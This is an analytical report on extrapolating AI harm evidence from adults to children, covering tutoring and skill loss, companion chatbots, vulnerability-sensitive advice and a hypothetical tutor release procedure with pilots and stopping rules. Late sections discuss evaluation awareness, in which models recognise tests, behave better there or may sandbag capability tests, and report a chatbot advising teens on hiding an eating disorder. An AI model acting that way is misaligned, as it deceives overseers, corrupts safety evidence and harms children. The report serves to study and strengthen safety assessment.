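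Experience could be another effect modifier. Contractor and Reyes describe a study by Autor and colleagues in which an AI drafting assistant improved the later unassisted work of senior patent lawyers but not of junior ones. If people need some expertise to learn from an AI system's work, school pupils should benefit least. But Contractor and Reyes also cite evidence that adults with less education kept some of their gains after losing access to AI. These results are too mixed to extrapolate safely to children.

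### Skills that later learning depends on

An adult trial can't measure the harm of never acquiring a basic skill, because the adults already have it. A developer who fails to learn one programming library can learn it next month, but a pupil who never learns to solve equations will struggle with the physics and statistics that build on them. Such a basic skill is the nearest equivalent in education to a drug target that a child needs for growth.

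According to PsyPost, pupils who rely on AI early may fail to develop such foundations. That is a reasonable prediction, but none of the experiments above lasted long enough to test it. Shen and Tamkin gave their quiz within minutes of the task, and Contractor and Reyes followed students for a week. Bastani and colleagues measured how pupils did soon after losing access to the tutor, so their result doesn't show whether the harm would have lasted, grown with another year of use, or disappeared after a few lessons without AI.

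Other studies have the same gap. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025) reports a trial in British classrooms in which human tutors supervised an AI model called LearnLM and approved most of its draft messages unchanged. The researchers acknowledge that measuring longer-term learning will take a different design, ideally one that gives each pupil the same kind of help for several months and uses external exams.

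The meta-analysis *Exploring the effect of GenAI on learning outcomes in higher education* found no significant link between the length of an intervention and its effect. It also found no significant difference between ChatGPT based on GPT-3.5 and on GPT-4, which gives mild support for applying old results to a new model. But both comparisons come from higher education. The studies were also all fairly short, so, as with corticosteroids and growth, they can't show what happens over years.

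Pupils may also be slower to notice the harm. Knowledge at Wharton reports that the Turkish pupils who had used AI, including high achievers, were too optimistic about their learning. The undergraduates with access to AI estimated its effect on their scores fairly accurately. The two studies asked about this differently, so the difference is only suggestive. If the difference is real, adults could correct a bad habit that pupils would continue, and a developer could not rely on pupils' complaints to reveal the problem.

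### Companionship in adults and teenagers

Some people use chatbots for company, and a chatbot that is good company might make them lonelier or dependent on it. If the developer meant it to be good company, and someone neglects friends because it is always kind and available, the harm comes from an intended capability.

In the largest experiment on this subject, researchers from MIT and OpenAI asked 981 adults, whose average age was 40, to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*). They randomly assigned each participant to use text, a neutral voice or a more emotionally engaging voice, and to talk about personal topics, impersonal topics or anything the participant liked.

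By the end of the study, participants were on average slightly less lonely but spent less time with other people. The study had no group without a chatbot, so Fang and colleagues can't rule out other causes, such as holidays or the time of year. People who used the chatbot more each day ended up lonelier, more emotionally dependent on it and less sociable, even after the researchers adjusted for participants' starting levels on these measures.

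The researchers randomised the type of chatbot and the topic, but participants decided how long to talk beyond the five-minute minimum. That last result is therefore observational, and becoming lonelier could have led people to use the chatbot more.

A smaller trial had the comparison group that Fang and colleagues lacked. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) reports that 183 participants either chatted with an AI companion or played word games every day for 21 days. The companion had no overall effect on loneliness or relationships, and four weeks later the word games had proved more habit-forming. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) describes the same comparison, using the companion app Replika. The result is somewhat reassuring about three weeks of use by people whom researchers have told to use a chatbot, but people who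 seek out a companion because they are lonely may respond differently.

The biggest recent source on young people is Gallup's online survey of about 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries, reported in *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (Gault, 2026). A third had used AI as a companion, and 68% had asked it for advice. Those who used it as a friend reported more loneliness, but a survey at a single time can't show which came first. Gallup's researchers acknowledge that loneliness may lead young people to AI, AI may affect their social lives, or something else may explain both.

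In both the survey and the adult experiment, lonelier people used chatbots more, or in a more personal way. This doesn't mean that the harm carries over from adults to teenagers. If lonely people of all ages turn to chatbots, the same pattern would appear in both groups even if chatbots made nobody lonelier. The survey also includes many adults, since its age range runs to 22.

The adults' low exposure is another problem. They used ChatGPT for 5.3 minutes a day on average, and the heaviest user averaged less than 28. Fang and colleagues cite an estimate that people spend about four times as long with companion chatbots as with ChatGPT. Their results can't support a prediction about a fifteen-year-old who talks to a companion for two hours every evening, because no adult in the study used ChatGPT nearly that much.

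In the antidepressant trials, results from the youngest adults were a useful warning about children. Extrapolating from adults to teenagers in the same way would mislead a chatbot developer. Among the adults Fang and colleagues studied, older participants were more likely to become emotionally dependent on the chatbot, so extending the trend to teenagers would imply that they are the safest users. The finding deserves little weight for teenagers because it came from an exploratory analysis and most of the participants were many years past adolescence.

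*I am here for you* (Kim, Xie and Yang, 2025) gives a reason to expect the opposite. The researchers showed 284 children aged 11 to 15, and a parent of each, two conversations in which a chatbot comforted a pupil whose ideas had been ignored by classmates. In one, the chatbot was warm and promised to always be there. In the other, it gave similar advice but made clear that it was an AI without feelings.

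| | Children | Parents, choosing for their child |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred the warm chatbot | 67% | 53% |
| Preferred the one that stressed it was an AI | 14% | 29% |
| Liked both equally | 19% | 18% |

The children rated their emotional closeness to the warm chatbot 3.6 out of 5, compared with 2.8 for the other. They also trusted the warm chatbot more, but did not find it significantly more helpful. Those who preferred it had worse family relationships and more anxiety than those who preferred the other, so it may appeal most to the children who are most at risk.

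This experiment measured first impressions from two short transcripts, not what happens to a child who uses such a chatbot for months. It also can't be used to compare how children and adults respond, because the parents chose for their child, not for themselves. Still, Kim and colleagues' results are a good reason for developers not to assume that a warmer style is harmless for children, even though people in the adult study who used the engaging voice were less dependent than those who used text.

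Teenagers may also be learning things from a companion that adults already know. Namvarpour, Chang and Razi (2026), in *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other*, analysed 3,930 Reddit posts relevant to teenagers' use of companion chatbots. People described comfort, exploring their identity and rehearsing relationships, as well as dependence, replacing friends with the chatbot and trouble at school. Some felt guilt or grief over the companion even though they knew it was artificial. If a teenager first learns about intimacy from a partner that never disagrees, this could affect later relationships in a way that no study of forty-year-olds would reveal.

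Like voluntary reports of drug side effects, the posts can't provide a rate, because nobody knows how many teenagers used a companion without posting about it. The adult evidence doesn't provide a reliable rate to apply to teenagers either. *Human-like conversational agents as social partners*, a review of this research, treats dependence and the displacement of friends as documented in some groups of users but not yet measured as causal effects in the population.

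Researchers can run trials of chatbots with young people. Feng, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *The Effectiveness of AI Chatbots in Alleviating Mental Distress*, set out to pool randomised trials in adolescents and young adults. Those chatbots were meant to relieve distress or encourage healthy behaviour, not to act as friends. A trial of companion chatbots in minors would be harder to justify, since researchers would be giving children a product they suspect is harmful. But Chatterjee (2026), in *Nearly 2 out of 3 teens and tweens use AI chatbots*, reports on a survey in which nearly half of American children aged 9 to 12 had already used a chatbot or companion. Researchers could instead ask some existing users to cut down and compare them with others who carry on as before.

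### The same advice for different people

In a trial by Bean and colleagues with 1,298 members of the public, language models did well on health questions by themselves, but people using the models did not. Good test results for a model alone may therefore not carry over to any of its users, and a developer has to check whether they do before asking whether results carry over from adults to children.

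The same answer may be safe for one user but not for another. A suggestion to skip meals for a day might do a healthy person no harm but endanger someone who takes insulin. This is equivalent to two patients responding differently to a drug at the same exposure.

In *Safe for Whom?*, Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues (2025) tried to measure how much this matters. They asked GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro questions about health and personal finance, without giving any details about the person asking. People with professional experience in healthcare or financial advice invented profiles of users with low, medium and high vulnerability. A highly vulnerable user might be poor, isolated and chronically ill. OpenAI's o3 model then rated the safety of each answer from 1 to 7, first for a generic user and then for the user in a given profile.

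| User's vulnerability | Rating for a generic user | Health advice, rated for this user | Financial advice, rated for this user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 5 | 5 to 6 | 5 to 6 |
| Medium | 5 | 4 | About 5 |
| High | 5 | 3 | 3 |

A rating of 5 means "safe" and 3 means "somewhat unsafe". The generic rating was about right or slightly too low for people with few problems, and too high for people with many. All three models showed this pattern, so it probably isn't a quirk of one of them.

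The direction of the result is more believable than its size. No one followed the advice, so the harms are predicted, not observed. Kempermann and colleagues also did not systematically check o3's ratings against human experts' ratings. A model that has just read about a client's illness and debts may give an answer a worse rating whether or not the answer would hurt that client.

In a second study, the researchers tested whether vulnerable users get safer answers when they mention their circumstances. They added up to five facts about the user to each question, choosing either the facts that ordinary users said they would be most likely to mention or those that professionals considered most relevant to safety. Neither choice fully closed the gap between the generic ratings and those for a particular user. A developer therefore can't count on the system to adapt to a new group just because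 its members describe their circumstances.

How this harm is classified depends on whether the developer describes the system's function as answering correctly for most people or as giving advice that suits the person asking. Either way, the developer needs to know how many of the new users resemble the vulnerable profiles.

### Do incidental harms carry over less well?

A developer can often check for incidental harms in a new group directly, without relying on evidence from another group. *The Ability of AI Therapy Bots to Set Limits With Distressed Adolescents* (Clark, 2025) tested whether ten public therapy and companion bots would endorse harmful ideas proposed by three fictional teenagers in distress. A developer could repeat the conversations with the same problems but an adult's age, and compare how often the bots endorsed the harmful ideas.

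Fang and colleagues' experiment shows how much such faults can vary with the way people use a system. They had another AI model check the chatbot's messages for various kinds of bad behaviour. On average, the chatbot ignored a user's boundaries, for example by failing to notice that someone was uncomfortable, in 3% of messages in text and 14% with the engaging voice. If teenagers preferred to talk and adults preferred to type, an overall rate from adults would be wrong for teenagers even if the system treated everyone alike. The developer could correct for this by reweighting the rates for text and voice, but testing the system again would be safer because people of different ages may say different things to it.

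Retesting is much harder for loss of skill or loneliness, because the harm depends on what people do with the system's output. Researchers have to observe people over time to measure it, and a study of children exposes them to the risk. Developers therefore need to extrapolate between user groups most when the harm comes from an intended capability.

Knowing an AI system's intended function is less useful for predicting harm in a new group of users than knowing a drug's target. A developer who knows the function can predict what the system will produce, but the output is what is most likely to be the same for everyone. Groups differ more in how they use the system, such as whether pupils try a problem before asking for the answer.

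Incidental harms also depend partly on the user. An invented dose injures only someone who believes it and takes it, and a child may be more likely to do so than a nurse. But for incidental harms, the developer can at least directly measure the first step, such as how often the system invents a dose, in conditions that resemble the new group's.

Nobody seems to have compared how well the two kinds of harm carry over, which would require measuring both in the same system with two groups of users, so it is unclear whether intended-capability harms carry over better. The evidence is strongest for loss of skill, and there it gives little reason to expect that they do, since the effect changed direction between two groups of adults. It is reasonable to use adult results to decide which harms to look for in teenagers, but not to estimate how large those harms will be.

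A direct test would be expensive but not complicated. Researchers could randomly assign both adults and pupils to work with or without the same tutor, teach everyone material that is new to them, and record the tutor's errors and how much people learn. Suppose the tutor reduces pupils' learning by 0.19 standard deviations, as GPT Base did, and doesn't reduce adults' learning. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference, the researchers would need about 870 people in each of the four groups, or nearly 3,500 in total, compared with 52 in Shen and Tamkin's trial. They would need more if they assigned whole classes instead of individuals.

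## Setting a limit on harm before release to a new user group

An assessor who uses adult results to predict how often an AI system will harm teenagers has to test the prediction and decide how much harm would be too much. These steps come from drug assessment and are not an established procedure for AI:

1. Name the harm and define what counts as a case.
2. Classify it as an intended-capability harm or an incidental one.
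3. List the effect modifiers that could differ in the new group.
4. Reweight the adult rates to match the new group.
5. Allow for the new group being more susceptible.
6. Test the system in the new group.
7. Monitor it after release, with a stated point at which to stop.

Suppose a company has assessed an AI maths tutor with adults and now wants to offer it to pupils aged 13 to 15. The company and its numbers are hypothetical.

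### Predicting the rate in teenagers

The company worries that learners will lose the ability to do maths without the tutor. So that two assessors would count the same cases, it defines a case as a learner who could solve a set of problems unaided at the start of term but can't solve a similar set at the end. Some people forget their maths with or without a tutor, so the adult study needed a comparison group. This example assumes that nobody in that group lost the skill, to keep the arithmetic simple.

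Lost skill is an intended-capability harm, so checking the tutor's answers won't reveal it, and the company has to measure what learners can do.

In the adult study, 20% of people who copied the tutor's answers lost the skill, compared with 4% of those who asked for hints. A quarter of the adults copied, so the overall rate was (0.25 × 20%) + (0.75 × 4%), or 8%. The company then lets a few classes try the tutor for two weeks and finds that 60% of the pupils copy. Reweighting the adult rates with the transport formula gives a rate of 13.6% for teenagers.

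Teenagers who copy might also lose more skill than adults who copy, perhaps because they have had less practice. The company has no good evidence of how much more, so it tries doubling both rates.

| | Share who copy | Risk for those who copy | Risk for those who ask for hints | Overall rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adults | 25% | 20% | 4% | 8% |
| Teenagers, after reweighting | 60% | 20% | 4% | 13.6% |
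| Teenagers, if twice as susceptible | 60% | 40% | 8% | 27.2% |

Copying is unlikely to be the only modifier. How good pupils were at maths beforehand and how long they use the tutor could matter too. But each added modifier splits the adult data into smaller groups. Four modifiers with two levels each give 16 kinds of learner, so a study of 400 adults would average only 25 of each.

The company should set its limit before it sees any results from pupils, because otherwise it could choose one that the results already meet. A sensible limit depends on how much the tutor helps, how serious the loss is, and whether a few lessons without the tutor would repair it. Suppose the company decides not to release the tutor if more than 15% of pupils would lose the skill. The reweighted prediction is below that limit but would exceed it if pupils were just over 10% more susceptible than adults. Adult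 data can't rule out a difference that small, so the company needs results from pupils.

### What a pilot of 100 pupils adds

The company runs a pilot for one term with 100 pupils, and 12 of them lose the skill. The 95% confidence interval for the true rate of loss is about 6% to 20%. The pilot tests some of the company's predictions better than others.

| Prediction | Rate | Chance of exactly 12 cases among 100 pupils |
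|---|---|---|
| Teenagers have the adult rate | 8% | 4.7% |
| Teenagers copy more | 13.6% | 10.9% |
| Teenagers copy more and are twice as susceptible | 27.2% | 0.01% |

Twelve cases practically rule out the last prediction. They favour the second over the first by only about two to one, so the pilot doesn't confirm that teenagers are at higher risk than adults.

The company also has to record how many of the pilot's pupils copied. If teachers were watching and only 30% of pupils copied, doubled susceptibility would give a rate of 17.6%, which is inside the interval. At home, the same pupils might copy 60% of the time, and the rate would be 27.2%. The company could therefore miss the greater susceptibility it is looking for if it runs the pilot in unusually favourable conditions.

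The observed rate of 12% is below the limit, but the interval extends well above it. A pilot with 72 cases among 600 pupils would have the same rate, and the top of its interval would be just under 15%. The company couldn't count on that result, because if the true rate is 12%, nearly half of pilots that size would have more than 72 cases. Borrowing from the adult data would narrow the interval without requiring as many pupils, but it would make the test circular.

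Changing the tutor might be cheaper. If the company makes it offer hints first, and copying falls to 20%, the predicted rate is 7.2%, or 14.4% with doubled susceptibility. Both are below the limit. The calculation assumes that pupils who would have copied learn as much from hints as pupils who chose them. The first group may click through the hints until the answer appears, so the company should repeat the pilot with the new version.

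### A fault that no adult encountered

The company also worries that the tutor might give dangerous dieting advice if a learner mentions food or weight. Such advice isn't part of a maths tutor's function, so the harm is incidental. The tutor never gave such advice in 2,000 sessions with adults. By the rule of three, the upper limit on the rate is 3 in 2,000, or 0.15% of sessions. Over ten million sessions, that would be up to 15,000 cases. The true number could be zero, but 2,000 sessions are too few to show that.

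Even for adults, this limit may be too low. The rule of three assumes that sessions are independent, but the 2,000 sessions might have come from 100 adults who had 20 each. If the fault appears only with people who have an eating disorder, the company has in effect tested 100 people, and the upper limit is about 3% of users.

The adult sessions give no upper limit on harm to teenagers. A 14-year-old who uses the tutor every evening might mention dieting, which an adult revising fractions may never do.

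But the company can test for this fault without exposing any children to it, by having another AI model simulate a pupil in 300,000 sessions. If the fault never appeared, the upper limit on its rate would be 1 in 100,000 sessions, or 100 cases in ten million. A drug company has no comparably cheap way to look for rare side effects. The limit applies to real pupils only if the simulated ones raise the same subjects in similar words. The conversations from the pilot would be a good starting point for the simulation.

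### When to stop

Monitoring protects pupils only if someone acts on the results, so the company should decide beforehand what would make it withdraw the tutor. For lost skill, it could test the first 500 pupils after a term and pause if more than 75 (15%) have lost skill. If the true rate is 12%, this rule would cause an unnecessary pause about 2% of the time. The company would pause about 70% of the time if the true rate is 16%, just above the limit, and more than 99% of the time if it is 20%.

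The company should also set the dates of its checks in advance. If it checked after every class and paused the release whenever the running rate exceeded 15%, a few early cases would often trigger a pause by chance.

For the dieting advice, the company could review conversations that mention food and pause at the fourth confirmed case in the first 100,000 sessions. If the true rate is 1 in 100,000, four or more cases would occur only about 2% of the time. Since a single case could seriously hurt a child, the company might reasonably pause at the first one instead.

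An AI company can withdraw a system from everyone within hours, which is much faster than recalling a drug. Fast withdrawal helps less when a harm takes a long time to appear. If lost skill causes trouble only in later courses, the company won't find out until many more pupils have used the tutor. Releasing the tutor to some schools first would limit the number affected and provide a comparison group.

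### Limits on what a model can do

Every limit so far has been on a rate of harm, which depends on who the users are and what they do. For some dangers, the company can instead set a capability ceiling, which is a limit on what the model can do. For example, a pupil might try to use the tutor to write malicious software. If skilled testers have tried hard to get working malicious software out of the model and failed, a 14-year-old is unlikely to succeed. The company can therefore apply this limit to teenagers without knowing how they differ from adults.

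AI researchers call this reasoning an inability argument. It is one way to build a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Engineers have long written safety cases for nuclear plants and air traffic control. In *Safety Cases* (2024), the standard inability argument for AI goes roughly as follows:

- A red team, a group that tries to make the system cause harm, works out how users or the system itself could cause an unacceptable outcome if there were no restrictions.
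- The team designs easier "proxy tasks", chosen so that a system that can't do them can't carry out the harmful plans either.
- The system fails the proxy tasks even after the developer has fine-tuned it to do them, and there is good reason to think that fine-tuning brings out whatever ability it has.
- The system will still be unable to do them if it learns or the developer modifies it after release.
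- The red team is about as good as real users at finding harmful plans.

The last condition allows the result to carry over to a new group. Thirteen-year-olds are less skilled than professional testers, but there may be millions of them, with plenty of time, and one might find a method that a small team missed. Fine-tuning provides some protection against this because it can bring out abilities that no prompt would.

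The developer must also avoid mistaking a refusal for an inability, because a model trained to refuse dangerous requests may fail a test it could easily pass. *GPT-6 Astra The System Card Alignment and What Comes Next*, a commentary on an OpenAI model, quotes OpenAI's description of capability tests that count refusals as successes. This scoring gives a cautious upper limit on what the model can do.

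A capability ceiling can't protect pupils from harms that require little capability. The Vindicator (2026) reports that in a watchdog group's 2025 tests, ChatGPT told researchers posing as 13-year-olds how to get drunk and hide an eating disorder. A much weaker model could have done the same. A ceiling also doesn't help with lost skill, because the tutor causes that by answering school maths questions correctly.

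*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) predicted that developers would rely on inability arguments at first, but that as models became more capable, they would have to argue instead that nobody would use the dangerous capabilities to cause unacceptable harm. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024) sets out an inability argument for cyberattacks, one of the areas where OpenAI can no longer make one. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI's assessment that the two models meet its "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity and its "High" threshold for biological and chemical capabilities.

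A company that builds a tutor on one of these models must rely on refusals and other safeguards to stop it from helping with a cyberattack. How often those safeguards fail depends on how skilfully and persistently users try to get around them, so the limit is again a rate, and the company needs to know how its own users are likely to behave. Mowshowitz also relays that OpenAI found the new models worse at resisting some of these attempts and adjusted the conditions under which they refuse high-risk requests.

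### A trial with novices in a biology laboratory

In an inability argument, failure by skilled testers is evidence that less skilled people will fail too, but failure by novices is not evidence that experts will fail. If novices can do something with a model's help, though, experts almost certainly can too.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a study of 153 adults with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. The participants had eight weeks to attempt five laboratory tasks that together model the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers randomly gave 77 of them access to leading AI models and the internet, and the other 76 access to the internet alone. The models had none of the safety filters that normally block dangerous requests.

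Four people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five without it (6.6%). The ratio was 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is compatible with AI making success more than twice as likely. Participants with AI did better in four of the five tasks. The clearest difference was in growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded with AI and 55.3% without it, though this could be due to chance.

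The trial was large for its kind but too small for such a difficult set of tasks. The researchers had expected 18.8% of participants without AI to complete the core tasks, almost three times the share that did. At the rates they observed, the trial had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. In an analysis of all the tasks together, which they designed after seeing the results, they estimated an improvement of about 1.4 times on a typical task, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

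This result is mildly reassuring about teenagers with access to the same models, since they are probably no more capable in a laboratory than undergraduates. It does not show that AI adds little for experts. Hong and colleagues suggest that experts can ask better questions and spot mistakes that novices may miss. In the trial, the models often produced incorrect genetic sequences, which an experienced biologist would be more likely to notice. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because laboratory technique is easier to learn by watching someone.

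The result also doesn't set a limit for later models. Most of the trial used models from the first half of 2025, and Hong and colleagues warn against treating it as an estimate of the worst case. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes a newer OpenAI test of how much of a simulated laboratory workflow GPT-6.2 Astra can carry out on its own. If a model can do more of the work itself, the user's inexperience matters less. A limit based on what novices achieved with older models would then be too low for new ones, even if the novices' own skills hadn't changed.

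### Why a limit can go out of date

Unlike a drug, the model behind a tutor may change several times during a school year. A system card is a developer's report on a model's tests and risks. OpenAI published its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) on 3 September and *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), on an update to two other models, on 7 October. It then published an *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), for GPT-6.1 Terra, on 26 October and its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) on 17 November. A pilot that began with GPT-6 Astra in September would still have been running when GPT-6.2 appeared.

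The tutor company could approve one specific version of the model and delay updates until it has repeated its tests. It can rerun the simulated sessions in a day or so, but measuring lost skill takes a school term. If an update barely changes the tutor's answers and hints, the company might reasonably check only whether pupils copy as often as before. A new model that solves problems from a photograph would call for a new pilot, because it could make copying much easier.

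Another weakness is that the tutor has no fixed dose. A doctor can tell a patient to take one tablet a day, but pupils decide how much to use a tutor and for what. Before exams, the share who copy might rise from 60% to 80%. Even if pupils were only as susceptible as adults, this would raise the rate from 13.6% to 16.8%, above the company's limit, without any change to the tutor.

The closest thing to a maximum dose is a limit on time. NBC Palm Springs' *OpenAI Launches ‘ChatGPT for Teens’ With New Youth Safety Protections* (2026) describes reminders, which teenagers can ignore, to take a break after using ChatGPT for 90 minutes within three hours. Teenagers or their parents can also set "Quiet Hours", when ChatGPT is unavailable. Neither measure distinguishes time spent getting hints from time spent copying, although the two carry very different risks in the tutor example.

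A model may also behave differently when there are signs that it is being tested, a problem that drug trials don't have. Researchers call the ability to detect such signs evaluation awareness. Nolan (2025), in *‘I think you’re testing me’*, reported that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 often recognised tests. According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI reported in November 2026 that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra. The news site Forkast reported that GPT-6 Astra had already shown evaluation awareness in 41.1% of samples in Apollo Research's tests at high reasoning effort.

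If a model behaves better in tests than in use, a clean test record is weaker evidence of safety. Suppose the model behind the tutor recognised 41% of the 300,000 simulated sessions as tests and behaved better in those than it would in use. Only the other 177,000 sessions would then be informative, and the upper limit would rise from 100 cases in ten million sessions to about 170. If the model recognised all of them, the simulations would provide no upper limit. The company can't easily tell how many sessions the model recognised, because a model may recognise a test without showing it.

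Evaluation awareness also threatens inability arguments, since a model could deliberately do badly on a test of dangerous capabilities. Mowshowitz raises this concern about GPT-6.2, whose results fell slightly on some biology tests, but he gives no evidence that it happened. Six days after publishing its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI added a caution that the absence of observed failures does not establish that a model is reliable in all settings.

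A pilot with real pupils is less vulnerable to this problem because real conversations contain fewer signs of a test, and because the company measures the pupils' skill instead of the model's behaviour.

### How companies and lawmakers protect minors now

OpenAI estimates whether a ChatGPT user is under 18. Its *Our approach to age prediction* (2026) lists the signals used, such as how old the account is, when the person is usually active and what age they gave. If OpenAI isn't confident about someone's age, it applies the protections for teenagers. An adult the system misclassifies can restore full access by taking a selfie for an identity-checking service. According to OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT*, the estimate can also override a date of birth the user gave.

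The protections work only for teenagers the system identifies as teenagers. Suppose the tutor company gives the hints-first version to pupils and the original to adults, but its age prediction mistakes one pupil in ten for an adult. If pupils are as susceptible as adults, the overall rate among pupils would rise only from 7.2% to 7.8%. If they are twice as susceptible, it would rise from 14.4% to 15.7%, which exceeds the limit. Pupils who want to copy also have a reason to pose as adults, so the pupils the system misses may be those at greatest risk.

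In August 2026, OpenAI combined several protections in a separate version of its chatbot, in which it automatically places users aged 13 to 17 (*Introducing ChatGPT for Teens*, 2026). Its Study Mode uses questions and step-by-step help, and the chatbot can redirect teenagers to it when they seem to be trying to take a shortcut with homework. Study Mode is similar to the hints-first tutor and to the version that Bastani and colleagues tested, which largely prevented the loss of learning in Turkish pupils. OpenAI mentions promising gains in student performance from its own early evaluation, but the relevant test is how well pupils do when they no longer have the tool.

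OpenAI also has separate rules for users under 18, which forbid its models to use romantic language, encourage emotional dependence or imply that they have feelings. These rules address a harm of companionship by changing the intended output, much as Study Mode does for loss of skill. Children in Kim and colleagues' experiment preferred the warmer chatbot, so some teenagers may look for a companion elsewhere.

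OpenAI has begun to publish tests of how its models respond to users under 18. It lists self-harm, eating disorders, violence, age-restricted goods and sexual content, all of which a developer can measure from the model's answers. The list doesn't include lost skill or loneliness. OpenAI's *Safety overview* reports that GPT-6 Astra applies age-appropriate boundaries more consistently than its predecessor. The tests also treat under-18s as one group, whereas drug regulators would want to know whether 13-year-olds differ from 17-year-olds.

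Not everyone thinks these measures are enough. Axios expected the launch to revive the debate over whether teenagers should use chatbots at all (*OpenAI debuts ChatGPT for Teens*, 2026). In *Child safety experts are skeptical of OpenAI's ChatGPT for Teens* (Bonifacic, 2026), child safety experts said that OpenAI must first prove it can be trusted. An expert quoted by The Vindicator called such announcements a step in the right direction but warned that they could give parents a "false sense of safety". The tutor example supports the experts' caution, because a safeguard that is sensible in principle can still leave the rate of harm above a reasonable limit, and only results from teenagers would show whether it does.

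U.S. states have adopted their own protections for children while Congress has not acted, according to PYMNTS's *States Move Ahead with AI Safeguards for Minors* (2026). Ambrose's *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* (2026) reports that state legislators had introduced nearly 100 chatbot safety bills by August 2026. Ambrose, who works at a technology policy think tank, opposes age verification and blanket bans, partly because they could cut children off from useful tools. She prefers parental controls, transparency and safeguards aimed at documented harms. The requirement that harms be documented would be hard to meet for slow harms such as lost skill, which nobody can document until many children have used the product for a long time.

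The EU AI Act comes closer to the procedure in the tutor example. Under the European Commission's *Article 9*, providers of high-risk AI systems must test them before release, using metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" chosen in advance. They must also consider data from monitoring after release, and whether the system, given its intended purpose, is likely to adversely affect people under 18.

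But the Act leaves the thresholds to the provider, and considering the effect on children doesn't necessarily mean running a pilot with them. The rules also cover only high-risk systems, so a tutor that only helps with homework might fall outside them. For the educational uses they do cover, the Digital Omnibus postponed the obligations to December 2027.
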